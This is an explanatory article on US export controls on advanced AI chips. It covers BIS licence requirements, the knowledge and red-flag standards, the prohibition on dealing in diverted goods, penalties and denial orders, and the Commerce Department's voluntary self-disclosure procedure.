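# US corporate self-disclosure and penalty policies in export control enforcement

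## How US export controls bind chip sellers and who punishes violations

US export controls are federal rules on which goods, software and technology may go abroad, to whom, and for what use. One set, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers commercial products and "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military applications. Since October 2022 the EAR have restricted sales of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips, chiefly to keep them from China. Companies that break the rules risk fines, a ban on exporting and, in serious cases, prosecution.

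A company that finds a possible violation in its own records can report it to the Commerce Department, the Justice Department, both or neither. Both departments publish policies on how they treat each choice and have revised them since 2022. The policies are especially important in the chip trade because a chip seller may well hold the first evidence that a customer has passed chips to a forbidden buyer, and the government has limited staff to look for that evidence.

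The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export takes an item out of the United States, a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer gives it a new user or use within the same foreign country. The rules therefore apply to a chip long after its first sale, and they can bind a reseller in Singapore as well as a manufacturer in California.

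### Which chip sales need a licence

Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), assigns classification numbers to controlled items. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. A seller needs a licence to send these items to China, which is in Country Group D:5, a group of countries under a US arms embargo.

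Licence requirements depend on a buyer's ownership as well as its location. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the company operates elsewhere. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Europe, for example, needs the same scrutiny as its parent. Some exporters began to doubt that the requirement still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme into which it had moved part of the requirement. BIS confirmed that it did still apply in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

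Further restrictions apply to companies on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that BIS considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy. BIS has also written a rule to cover affiliates of certain listed companies, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027. A licence requirement is not always a ban. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended BIS's presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau, and BIS began to review applications case by case.

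BIS's latest interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. It also needs a licence to ship them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller meets certain reporting conditions.

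The data-centre control covers conduct that BIS had long left unregulated. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the old position to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that the EAR did not cover the supply of computing capacity over a network. Under that opinion, a Chinese company could rent time on chips in a third country even if shipping those chips to it would have required a licence. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulations' measure of computing capacity, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), considers some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge, so the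 status of older contracts may remain in dispute.

### From chip designer to data centre

An AI chip usually passes through several companies before anyone uses it. The designer commissions a foundry to make the chip, then sells it to a server maker. The server maker may sell its servers directly to a large customer or through a distributor, which may also supply smaller resellers. The customer installs the servers in a data centre that it owns or rents space in. It may also rent out the computing power to others. Each firm in the chain tends to know its immediate buyer fairly well and the buyer's buyer much less well.

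Diversion means moving goods to a user, use or country other than the one declared or allowed, and it can happen at any of these handovers. A domestic buyer may send servers abroad without the required licence. An overseas intermediary may pass them to someone other than the customer named on the order. David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that violators were diverting more goods and using increasingly complex international networks to hide it. He cited recent indictments in Texas and Florida over smuggling and unlicensed exports of advanced AI chips.

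Export controls can apply even when goods do not cross another border. One of the penalties Peters listed, 1.5 million dollars against Exyte Management, was for failing to prevent in-country transfers to companies on the Entity List. Under the November 2026 rule, a licence can be required even if the chips stay in the same building. If a data centre begins to supply computing power above the threshold to Chinese-headquartered customers after receiving its chips, that change of use requires a licence, whether or not the firm holding the chips took part in the original sale. Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one risk restrictions on future exports to them.

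BIS now expects chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to check who their customers are, including any direct or indirect owners from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A chip designer several sales removed from the final user can ask for this information but often depends on a distributor or server maker to collect it.

### Civil liability without intent, criminal liability with it

An export control violation can be civil, criminal or both, depending mainly on the violator's state of mind. ECRA's penalty section, *Penalties* in the U.S. Code, allows the Commerce Department to impose a civil penalty for any violation of the Act, the EAR or a licence without proving intent. A company that misclassifies a chip in good faith and ships it without the necessary licence has still broken the law.

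Some of the prohibitions apply only to those who act with knowledge. For instance, no one may sell, transport, finance or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. The new data-centre control also has a knowledge requirement. A chip designer that makes a lawful sale is therefore not automatically liable for everything a later buyer does, but it may become liable if it learns enough to meet the knowledge standard and carries on.

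Criminal liability requires wilfulness, which broadly means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. ECRA's criminal penalties apply to anyone who wilfully commits, attempts to commit, conspires to commit, or aids and abets a violation. The same unlicensed shipment could therefore be a civil violation if the exporter was careless, but a crime if the exporter had read the rule and falsified the paperwork to get round it.

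### The maximum fines and prison terms

Congress set the maximum civil penalty for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is adjusted for inflation and rose from $364,992 in 2024 to $374,474 on 15 January 2025, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The new figure also applies to older violations that the department penalises after that date. The sum did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left the October 2025 price data needed for the formula unavailable. In its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget office told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts.

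The maximum penalty the department can impose is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. The fixed sum applies to transactions worth less than $187,237, so a $20,000 shipment can in principle bring a penalty of almost 19 times its value. Above that threshold, the maximum grows with the sale, reaching $20 million for a $10 million order. AI servers are expensive enough that the maximum for a chip seller will usually be twice the transaction's value.

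In February 2026, Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, paid 252 million dollars to settle a case over illegal exports to a company on the Entity List. Peters described this as the statutory maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions and therefore implies that they were worth about 126 million dollars. He nonetheless told Congress that ECRA's financial penalties were too low to deter violations, and compared them with the maximum of roughly 1.2 million dollars per violation for arms exports.

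That comparison matters less for large chip sales, because the fixed sum doesn't affect the maximum fine once a sale is big enough. A higher multiple would have far more effect. A bill in the current Congress, *Increase of Civil Penalties Under Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would change both numbers, to 1.2 million dollars or four times the transaction value. For the sales in the Applied Materials case, it would have doubled the maximum to about 504 million dollars. Legislation to raise the fines was still pending in September 2026, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

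These figures are maximums. ECRA lets the Commerce Department set standards for lower penalties based on the seriousness of the violation, the violator's culpability and mitigating factors, including a record of cooperation in disclosing the violation. The statute therefore provides a basis for disclosure credit, but Congress left the amount to the department.

ECRA allows a criminal fine of up to 1 million dollars per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. That fine is smaller than the civil maximum for any single sale worth more than half a million dollars, but a conviction is worse for a company because of its other consequences. The court must order forfeiture of property used in the violation, the exported items, and property traceable to the gross proceeds, with no deduction for the seller's costs. A convicted company may also lose its right to export.

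### Why a denial order can cost more than a fine

The Commerce Department can bar a violator from exporting by issuing an order that denies its export privileges. Under Part 764 of the EAR, *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, such an order can revoke a company's existing licences, stop it from sending any item subject to the EAR abroad, and restrict its access to such items from others. Anyone else who does what the order prohibits, such as a supplier or freight company, also commits a violation.

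Even the maximum civil fine is tied to the unlawful sales the government can identify, while a denial order also restricts lawful sales. A year without exports could cost a chip designer with mostly overseas customers many times as much as any fine for a few diverted shipments. A foreign distributor of US chips might have almost nothing left to sell. The loss from a denial order is harder to predict than a fine because BIS has wide discretion and can write a narrower order that lets part of the business continue.

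BIS can also act before it has proved a violation, by issuing a temporary denial order when one is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. It may deny export privileges to a criminally convicted party for up to 10 years from the date of conviction, and may extend the denial to people and firms connected with that party through ownership, control or position.

### Who investigates and who prosecutes

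BIS writes the EAR, decides on licence applications and enforces the rules, though other parts of the government can intervene. BIS said in its press release on the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

Within BIS, the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) investigates suspected violations. ECRA authorizes subpoenas, inspection of company records, seizure of goods and arrests. OEE also receives companies' disclosures and proposes civil penalties. It can close a case without action, send a warning letter, negotiate a settlement or bring formal charges. A company that refuses to settle has a right to a hearing before any civil penalty takes effect.

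The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) prosecutes criminal export control cases, often with the local US attorney's office. OEE may refer a case to the Justice Department even when the company reported itself. OEE then tells the prosecutors about the disclosure, but under the EAR they alone decide how much weight to give it. Disclosing only to the Commerce Department therefore does not resolve a company's potential criminal liability.

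The enforcement staff is small for its workload, so it has good reason to want companies to bring it information. Peters's organisation, which includes OEE and a separate analysis office, had a budget of 87 million dollars in fiscal year 2025. Its cases produced 192 million dollars in criminal and administrative penalties that year and more than 81 million in criminal forfeitures, but Peters told the subcommittee that the volume and complexity of violations plainly exceeded its resources.

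### Reports about oneself, reports about others and reports the law requires

One of three reasons a company may write to BIS about a violation is to make a voluntary self-disclosure, which reports that the company itself may have broken the rules. The EAR encourage such disclosures but generally do not require them. If a disclosure meets the conditions, OEE counts it in the company's favour when setting a penalty.

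A tip, which BIS calls a disclosure concerning others, is about somebody else's conduct, such as a customer that appears to have resold servers to a barred buyer. Under the EAR, a person who learns of a violation "may notify" OEE, and this provision is expressly excluded from the reporting requirements whose breach is a violation. A company that only suspects a customer does not break the rules just by staying silent.

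Other reports are mandatory. Some are conditions of a sale, such as those the November 2026 rule requires for shipments to US-headquartered companies in the five higher-risk countries. An older duty, which is easier to overlook, requires anyone who has made a statement to BIS to correct it in writing immediately after receiving information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know that a material fact has changed.

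Suppose a distributor tells BIS in a licence application that a particular data centre will use a batch of servers, and later learns that the customer sent them elsewhere. The distributor must correct its statement to BIS, and may also report what else it knows about the customer. If its own staff shipped more servers after learning of the diversion, it also has a possible violation of its own to disclose.

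## When a customer's diversion becomes the seller's own violation

Suppose a server maker sells AI servers to a data-centre company in Japan. The sale needs no licence, but the buyer then breaks the EAR by secretly shipping the servers on to China. If the server maker checked its customer and saw no sign of the plan, it has probably done little wrong.

The server maker still faces some risk, though. The basic rule against unlicensed exports, the first of ten in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, depends on an item's country of ultimate destination and has no knowledge requirement. If the buyer meant the servers for China from the start, BIS could argue that the server maker's own shipment needed a licence. The bigger risk arises if the server maker learns about the diversion and keeps doing business with the customer, because it can then commit a new violation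 based on what it knows.

### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, a company knows a fact if it is certain of it or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Under BIS's definition, this awareness can be inferred from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. The same definition applies where a rule uses a phrase such as "reason to know".

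A sales manager who reads an email from the customer about moving the servers to Shenzhen has actual knowledge. A manager who approves the order after learning that the customer's "data centre" is an empty office, or who tells colleagues not to ask where the servers are going, may be aware of a high probability of diversion.

The definition sets no percentage for "high probability". Carelessness alone doesn't meet the definition, so a seller that misses a warning a more careful firm would have caught does not automatically have knowledge of the diversion. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing the words "high probability", but the current definition includes neither change.

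It is harder to establish what a company knows than what one of its employees knows. BIS holds that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, so a company could be liable for what a regional salesperson discovered even if head office never heard of it. Discussing BIS's case against Amplifier Research, Export Law Blog objected that neither the definition of knowledge nor the list of violations settles whether every employee's knowledge counts. In the case against another exporter, Unisol, GW Thompson Law questioned whether a tip-off from outside the company could prove knowledge when the charging letter did not address whether the recipient had read it. The same question would arise if a chip seller had an unopened email from a journalist about one of its customers.

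### Red flags and the duty to inquire

A red flag is a warning sign in a transaction that obliges the seller to inquire before going ahead. BIS sets out the procedure in its "know your customer" guidance, a supplement to Part 732 of the EAR. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. Once one appears, the seller must look into the end use, the end user or the final destination, and then reconsider everything it has learned. If there is an innocent explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the seller should drop the sale or give BIS the facts, for example in a licence application, and wait. If it ships without resolving its doubts, it risks a finding that it had knowledge.

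BIS's general list of red flags includes a buyer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, one who offers cash for a very expensive item that would normally be financed, and an order that names a freight company as the final destination. BIS added 11 red flags for AI chips in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025). These include a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling or space to run the servers, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm its users are headquartered outside China.

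Some of the new red flags are very broad. One applies to any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another applies to customers that received some before then and many more since. Because the market has grown so fast, the two together probably cover most large buyers of AI servers, so neither can amount to knowledge by itself, though each gives a seller a reason to ask questions. If a data centre doesn't have enough electricity for the servers it has ordered, that is much stronger evidence that the servers are going somewhere else.

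The same guidance lists seven checks for new customers and cloud providers. BIS advises sellers to check when the customer was founded and who owns it, obtain an end-use and end-user certificate, and get written confirmation from the data centre that the end user may operate there. It also recommends site visits or independent auditors, and extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

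In practice, these checks go only slightly further than the older rule, under which a seller with no red flags need not verify anything. That is because missing information can now be a red flag. BIS's list includes an unknown delivery or installation address and a parent company whose location the seller cannot determine. A seller that never asks for these details will have a red flag on most orders.

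### The ban on dealing in diverted goods

Knowledge matters so much because section 764.2(e) of the EAR, in BIS's *Part 764*, prohibits many activities involving an item subject to the EAR if the person knows that a violation connected with that item has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. General Prohibition Ten restates this rule. The prohibited activities include buying, selling, using, storing, transporting, forwarding, financing and "otherwise" servicing the item. Section 764.2(e) also covers negotiations to bring any of these about.

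A seller can therefore commit its own violation, in addition to the customer's original one, if it does something on the list after it has the relevant knowledge, even if that activity would ordinarily be lawful.

BIS states in *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* that the prohibition on dealing with unlawfully exported items covers non-US third parties, so it can apply to a repair firm in Dubai. The EAR's licence exceptions, which allow some exports without an individual licence, cannot override it. The underlying statute, in the U.S. Code, allows such dealings with valid authorisation, and a company can ask BIS for permission.

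BIS reads the prohibition literally and broadly, according to *New U.S. Guidance Raises the Export Controls Due Diligence Bar*, a 2024 note by the law firm Hughes Hubbard. In May 2025 BIS warned that merely using advanced chips made in China could be a violation, but the wording of the rule is general. A data centre that bought diverted servers in good faith could break the rule by continuing to run them after it learned how they had been exported.

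### From the first order to the next one

#### Before the sale

General Prohibition Ten covers violations that are about to occur or are intended, so it applies before anything illegal has happened. Suppose the Japanese customer is a year old, has almost no online presence and wants 200 servers delivered to a freight company. The server maker has to ask where the servers will run. If the customer names a data centre and its operator has never heard of the customer, the server maker probably has knowledge of an intended diversion and cannot ship. If a site visit confirms that the customer has space and power for the servers, and a check of its ownership raises no concerns, the sale can go ahead.

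Customers sometimes won't say who the end user is. Fisher-Owens, an export controls lawyer, told the sanctions-risk research firm Kharon in 2026 that exporters had until recently been able to require Chinese distributors to name their end users. Beijing had since told Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions, and he expected cooperation to become harder to get. An exporter that can't get the name still has an unresolved red flag, even if the distributor's reasons for withholding it are understandable.

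Whether a seller needs a licence in the first place can also depend on what it knows. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that would train AI models for Chinese-headquartered companies could require a licence if the seller knew the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The November 2026 data-centre control has no condition about how the models will be used. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the seller's knowledge at the time of the transaction that counts. A seller is much more likely to learn who a data centre's customers are than what they do with their models.

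#### After delivery, when doubts arise

A seller does not commit a violation merely by discovering that a customer has diverted a delivered server. It need not report the customer unless another duty applies, such as the duty to correct an earlier statement to BIS. But General Prohibition Ten restricts what the seller does next. If half the order is still in a warehouse and the seller now knows that those servers will also be diverted, it cannot release them. If it sold the servers on credit, any further financing could also violate the prohibition.

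BIS's October 2024 guidance for banks, *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions*, explains how a red flag found after a transaction affects later ones. BIS does not expect a bank to check every payment for red flags before processing it, but a bank that finds one afterwards may have knowledge for the purposes of its next transaction with the same customer. If the bank cannot resolve certain serious red flags, BIS recommends that it refrain from further transactions with the parties involved. A chip seller could hardly expect more lenient treatment, since BIS acknowledges that exporters generally know more than banks about whether the EAR apply to an item.

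#### When the customer asks for repairs, software or spare parts

After-sales support can create liability even without a new sale. If the customer returns a faulty server and its logs show that it has been running in China, repairing it would mean servicing an item that the seller knows was unlawfully exported. There is no exception for a warranty or an existing support contract.

Providing a software update or a replacement part may count as servicing the diverted server. The update or part is also an item in its own right, so sending it to China may need a separate licence. Read literally, the prohibition also covers storing, returning or disposing of the broken server in the workshop, so the seller may need BIS's permission before doing anything with it.

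#### When the customer orders again

A repeat order differs from a repair because the new servers have not been involved in a violation. The earlier diversion matters as evidence of what the customer will do with them. In guidance published in July, BIS (2024) advised that if a customer has probably diverted goods before, the seller should not ship anything more until it finds affirmative information that the diversion has stopped. A bare promise from the customer is unlikely to be enough. The seller should also keep detailed records of what it learned, how it verified it and why it decided to proceed.

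### Letters that put a seller on notice

The July 2024 guidance describes four ways BIS warns individual companies about parties that are not on its public lists. They differ in how much the recipient has to do in response.

| Type of warning | What BIS tells the company | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier list letter | These foreign parties present a diversion risk, whether or not you have dealt with them | Look for red flags and resolve any before a sale |
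| Project Guardian request | Watch for this party, or for inquiries about this item | Refuse or suspend the order and contact the local enforcement office |
| Red flag letter | Your customer may have diverted the same type of item that you sold it | Resolve the red flag, or else refuse the order or apply for a licence |
| "Is informed" letter | These transactions now need a licence | Apply for a licence before going ahead |

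BIS developed much of this guidance with Russia in mind. Some of the letters it sent in 2024 named more than 600 suspect foreign parties, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Sets Higher KYC Standards for Companies and Universities* (2024). Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, also encouraged recipients to buy trade data and screen their customers against it. The methods are not limited to Russia, and BIS could use any of them to warn a server maker about a reseller.

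A red flag letter or Project Guardian request makes it much harder for a company to deny knowledge. BIS considers either one notice of a high probability of a violation. If the company goes ahead without a licence and without resolving the concern, BIS will treat that as an aggravating factor in any enforcement case. A company that voluntarily gives BIS information in response to a Project Guardian request earns credit in any later case against it, even one about unrelated conduct.

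### From actual knowledge to high probability

Some export lawyers think BIS is changing how it proves cases. In *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, Carlson and Huneke argued in early 2024 that BIS used to look for evidence that a company actually knew of a violation, and was now preparing to rely on warning signs that the company ignored. The EAR's definition of knowledge has included the words "high probability" since 1996, but Carlson and Huneke expected BIS to begin using that language as prosecutors had long used it in foreign bribery cases, where the law has contained the same definition since 1988.

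The bribery cases show how such proof works. Carlson and Huneke cite *United States v. Kozeny*, a 2011 appeal decision about a defendant who invested in a former Soviet state. He knew that corruption was pervasive there, especially in privatisations. He had also seen press reports accusing his business partner of corruption, and put shell companies between himself and that partner. Together these facts could show awareness of a high probability of bribery. A comparable case against a chip seller might combine reports of smuggling through a particular country with a newly founded customer there whose owner the seller never identified.

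Carlson and Huneke think that a seller faced with serious red flags cannot defend itself by saying it had no proof of diversion, and that it needs to have done enough checking to know diversion would not happen.

BIS's later guidance gives their prediction some support. In October 2024 it told banks that certain red flags could by themselves constitute knowledge, such as a customer refusing to give details about end users or ownership, or a payment being rerouted at the last minute away from a country of concern. BIS went further in its May 2025 warning about Chinese-made chips, declaring in advance a high probability that producing certain chips had required a US licence. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) called this the first presumption of its kind and predicted that BIS would use it in future cases. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls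 on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) likewise argued that the May 2025 documents, though not regulations, confer knowledge on exporters and can trigger licence requirements.

Huneke is a partner at Hughes Hubbard, and Carlson works for a consultancy. These lawyers are not entirely independent, because they all advise companies that might buy more compliance help if the risk looked greater, but they describe BIS's guidance accurately.

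There is less evidence that BIS has changed its charges. Kharon's review of the penalties in early 2026 found that almost every case involved supplies to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian supplier, told BIS it had not known that its unlicensed sales to SMIC subsidiaries were illegal. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary had not realised that transfers within China could need a licence. Civil liability for unlicensed supply does not require knowledge, so BIS could penalise these companies without proving that they had ignored a high probability of diversion. The cases therefore provide little evidence of whether a charge based on ignoring that probability would succeed against a seller deceived by its customer. Carlson and Huneke accept that a company might defeat such a charge in court, but only after a costly investigation and perhaps a temporary loss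 of its export privileges.

### Why a seller might prefer not to look

The rules give a seller a reason to avoid learning too much about where its goods end up. If a server maker traces the machines it has already delivered and finds nothing wrong, it has spent money for reassurance. If it finds that a customer diverted them, it has to stop supporting those machines and will probably lose the customer's future orders. It may also discover that its own staff shipped goods despite earlier warnings, and it will have created records that BIS can subpoena. If it had not looked, it might have gone on selling without the knowledge that makes the sales unlawful.

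A seller that investigates a customer may also have to decide whether to disclose what it finds. BIS treats a firm's deliberate choice not to disclose a significant apparent violation of its own as an aggravating factor, but only if the firm has uncovered the violation. Competition adds to the pressure not to investigate, since a rival that asks fewer questions may take the orders a careful seller turns down.

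BIS guidance tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will go. Deliberately avoiding such information does not shield a company from liability and would usually count as an aggravating factor. A company may also be self-blinding if it has no procedure for getting employees' concerns to senior managers.

A seller that has received a serious warning about a customer has good reason to investigate. If it ignores the warning and ships, BIS can still infer that it had knowledge of the diversion, and the seller will have no evidence of good faith. If it investigates, it may find an innocent explanation and keep the sale. At worst, it loses the order but avoids committing a violation of its own.

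It is a weaker answer when the seller has had no warning. Wilful avoidance means more than a lack of curiosity, and a seller without red flags has no duty to look for them unless the EAR expressly require a check. The May 2025 guidance narrows this gap for direct customers by treating some missing information as a red flag. It does much less to make a seller follow servers after installation, or to make a chip designer investigate buyers several sales down the chain. A designer that built a system to track its chips would learn about more diversion and would then have to turn away more business.

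## How a company discloses a violation to the Commerce Department

Suppose the server maker investigates its Japanese customer and finds that the customer sent the first batch of servers to China. It also finds that one of its own sales managers learned this and then released a second batch. The company may itself have committed a violation. Section 764.5 of the EAR sets out how to report it to OEE, when a report earns credit, and what OEE may do next.

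### Three memoranda and a rule

Section 764.5 has been in the EAR since 1996, but much of its current form dates from 2022 to 2024. In those years Axelrod, then head of enforcement at BIS, issued three policy memoranda, which BIS then wrote into the regulations.

On 30 June 2022 Axelrod split disclosures into two tracks so that his staff could spend less time on minor ones, a change he explained in a speech published with BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Announces Changes to Administrative Enforcement Program* (2022). OEE would close minor cases within 60 days of the final submission. It would assign an agent and a Commerce Department lawyer to each of the others, and the Justice Department would add an attorney in the most serious cases. Axelrod also ended settlements in which a company neither admitted nor denied what it had done. Companies now have to admit their conduct to get the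 lower penalty that comes with settling, partly so that other exporters can learn from it.

In the memorandum of 18 April 2023, Axelrod made it an aggravating factor for a company to find a serious violation and choose not to disclose it. Until then, deliberate nondisclosure had counted neither for nor against a company, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Policy Memo to Incentivize More Disclosures of Export Violations* (2023). Axelrod wanted companies that made this choice to "risk incurring concrete costs". The memorandum also encouraged companies to report violations by others.

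On 16 January 2024, Axelrod announced four changes to reduce the paperwork for self-disclosure (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, *Axelrod Announces Self-Disclosure Updates*, 2024). Companies could combine minor violations into one quarterly filing, describe them in a shorter account, and file everything by email. He also simplified how BIS handles requests to take corrective action with unlawfully exported goods.

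BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), a final rule effective on 16 September 2024, added these policies to the EAR, so exporters no longer had to piece the procedure together from several documents. It also made the policies harder to drop quietly, since BIS would have to publish another rule to remove them. BIS could do that without seeking public comment, as it did when it adopted this rule, because export control rules are exempt from the usual comment requirement.

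### Why silence can raise the penalty

Disclosure is still voluntary, but under section 764.5 it now counts as a mitigating factor, and deliberately not disclosing a significant violation counts as an aggravating one. In the example, the server maker falls under this policy because of the sales manager's second shipment, not the customer's diversion.

A company that hid a significant violation used to lose only the credit it could have earned by disclosing it, but now it may also face a higher penalty. BIS also reserved the option to bring charges in cases it might otherwise have closed with a warning letter. BIS mainly argues that not disclosing a violation can add to the harm, because the government can respond in ways that a company cannot. For example, a server maker can stop shipping to a customer, but it can't seize the servers or put the buyer on the Entity List.

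A company's decision not to disclose a violation may count against it in several ways when OEE sets a penalty. Besides applying the new aggravating factor, OEE considers the decision when it judges the quality of the company's compliance programme. It might also treat the silence as evidence of concealment, a separate aggravating factor. The 2024 rule deleted a note in BIS's penalty guidelines stating that failure to file a disclosure was not concealment.

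BIS deleted the only sentence saying that silence is not concealment, so companies can no longer quote it in their defence. But BIS did not write the opposite rule in its place, so not every failure to disclose counts as concealment. The law firm Steptoe told clients that BIS had made clear that silence is not concealment, which is hard to reconcile with the deletion. The safer reading is that OEE can now argue either way, depending on the facts.

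BIS has not set a deadline after which it treats a company that is still deciding whether to disclose as having chosen not to. A company that is still investigating whether a violation occurred has not clearly made that choice. It will find it harder to claim that it is undecided if its managers have read the investigator's report and let six months pass.

### The conditions for credit

The most important condition is timing. OEE must receive the information before it or another US agency has both learned the same or substantially similar information from someone else and begun an investigation or inquiry in connection with it. A tip that hasn't led to an investigation or inquiry should therefore not disqualify a disclosure. But a company usually can't tell what information the government has received or whether any agency has begun looking into it, and the condition covers every federal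 agency, including customs and the FBI.

A chip seller has particular reason to worry about this because many other people may know about a diversion. A freight company, a bank, a rival or a disgruntled employee could report it first. If the seller learned of the diversion from a newspaper article, investigators may well have read it too. The government may also get better at finding cases itself. Peters told Congress that the President's 2026 budget called for a 123 percent increase in funding for export enforcement, and that BIS planned to spend new resources on staff and analytics, among other things.

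Senior management must also know about the disclosure and have authorised it. If a compliance officer emails OEE without telling the chief executive, the email does not count as the company's disclosure. It could even count as information from another source, in which case the company can no longer earn credit by coming forward once OEE opens an inquiry.

Meeting these conditions does not entitle a company to any particular reduction. OEE alone decides how much weight to give a disclosure, and aggravating factors can outweigh it. Section 764.5 expressly creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

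### The short report for minor violations

Section 764.5 defines a minor or technical violation as one with none of the aggravating factors in section III(A) of the penalty guidelines. *BIS Streamlines Voluntary Self-Disclosure Requirements*, by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, lists these factors: wilfulness, recklessness or gross negligence, concealment, a pattern of violations, prior notice that the conduct was unlawful, and the involvement of management. BIS's examples of minor violations include immaterial mistakes in electronic export filings, records lost to a flood or a computer virus, and use of the wrong licence exception when another one was available.

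For these violations, a company sends OEE an abbreviated report that names a contact person and describes the general nature and extent of the violations, including the destinations, the parties, and the number, classification and value of the items. The company can use a spreadsheet. On its *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* web page, BIS also asks the company to explain why it does not consider the violations significant and what it has done to fix the problem. The company need not attach supporting documents or review the past five years unless OEE asks it to.

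A company can combine several minor violations in one quarterly filing if they occurred in the preceding quarter. Read literally, this rule excludes an old error found in an annual audit, although on its website BIS asks only that the violations be close together in time. The company could still report the old error by itself in the short form.

The boundary between minor and significant violations is less clear than the definition suggests. Suppose a seller ships one AI server without a licence because it misread a corporate chart and missed the buyer's Chinese parent. If the seller was only careless, the factors in section III(A) may all be absent, and the violation looks minor. But BIS tells companies on its website to consider sections III(A) to III(C), and section III(C) covers harm to the aims of the export controls. An advanced AI server in the hands of an unlicensed Chinese buyer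 could easily cause such harm.

The EAR direct companies to use the full procedure when in doubt. A company loses little by following that advice, because OEE can demand a full account anyway if it suspects an aggravating factor, and the company then has 180 days to produce it. Vinson & Elkins also warn that a company using the short form has to judge for itself whether its conduct was reckless or its managers were involved. A misleading statement to BIS is itself a violation, so a quick filing could leave the company worse off than a slow one.

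### The full report for significant violations

A significant violation involves at least one of the section III(A) factors, as the sales manager's shipment does. The company should notify OEE as soon as possible after discovering such a violation, before its full investigation. The initial notification can be brief, with the names of the company and a contact person and a description of the general nature and extent of the suspected violations.

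Companies normally notify OEE by email. When there is no time to write, under Bureau of Industry and Security rules they should contact OEE promptly and confirm the details in writing later. This could happen if servers shipped without the required license are in a warehouse in Singapore and the government may still be able to stop the buyer from collecting them.

OEE then tells the company in writing when it received the notification. That date starts a 180-day period for submitting the full account, and it can protect the company's credit while the investigation continues. If a complete account arrives on time, OEE treats everything in it as disclosed on the date of the initial notification, including violations that the notification did not mention.

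Suppose the server maker notifies OEE on 1 March about one shipment and finds six more over the summer. In May, customs officers open an inquiry into one of those six. The server maker can still get credit for all seven if its full account reaches OEE by 28 August. If it misses the deadline, it commits no additional violation, but it may lose some or all of the credit. Credit for the shipment that customs is investigating would be most at risk, because the company could no longer rely on the March date, which came before the inquiry.

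OEE's director can extend the deadline if that would serve the government's interests or if the company reasonably needs more time. The company must ask before the deadline, propose a timetable, and show that it began its review promptly and has worked quickly since. As a condition of an extension, the director can require the company to adopt interim compliance measures or to agree to pause the statute of limitations, which gives the government more time to bring a case.

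BIS recommends that the review cover the five years before the initial notification. A company may review a shorter period, but it gets no credit for violations it fails to disclose, and OEE may find them later. The current limitation period is also five years, but BIS is seeking to double it to ten, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). If Congress extends the period and BIS keeps its five-year recommendation, companies that follow it could leave years of potential liability unexamined.

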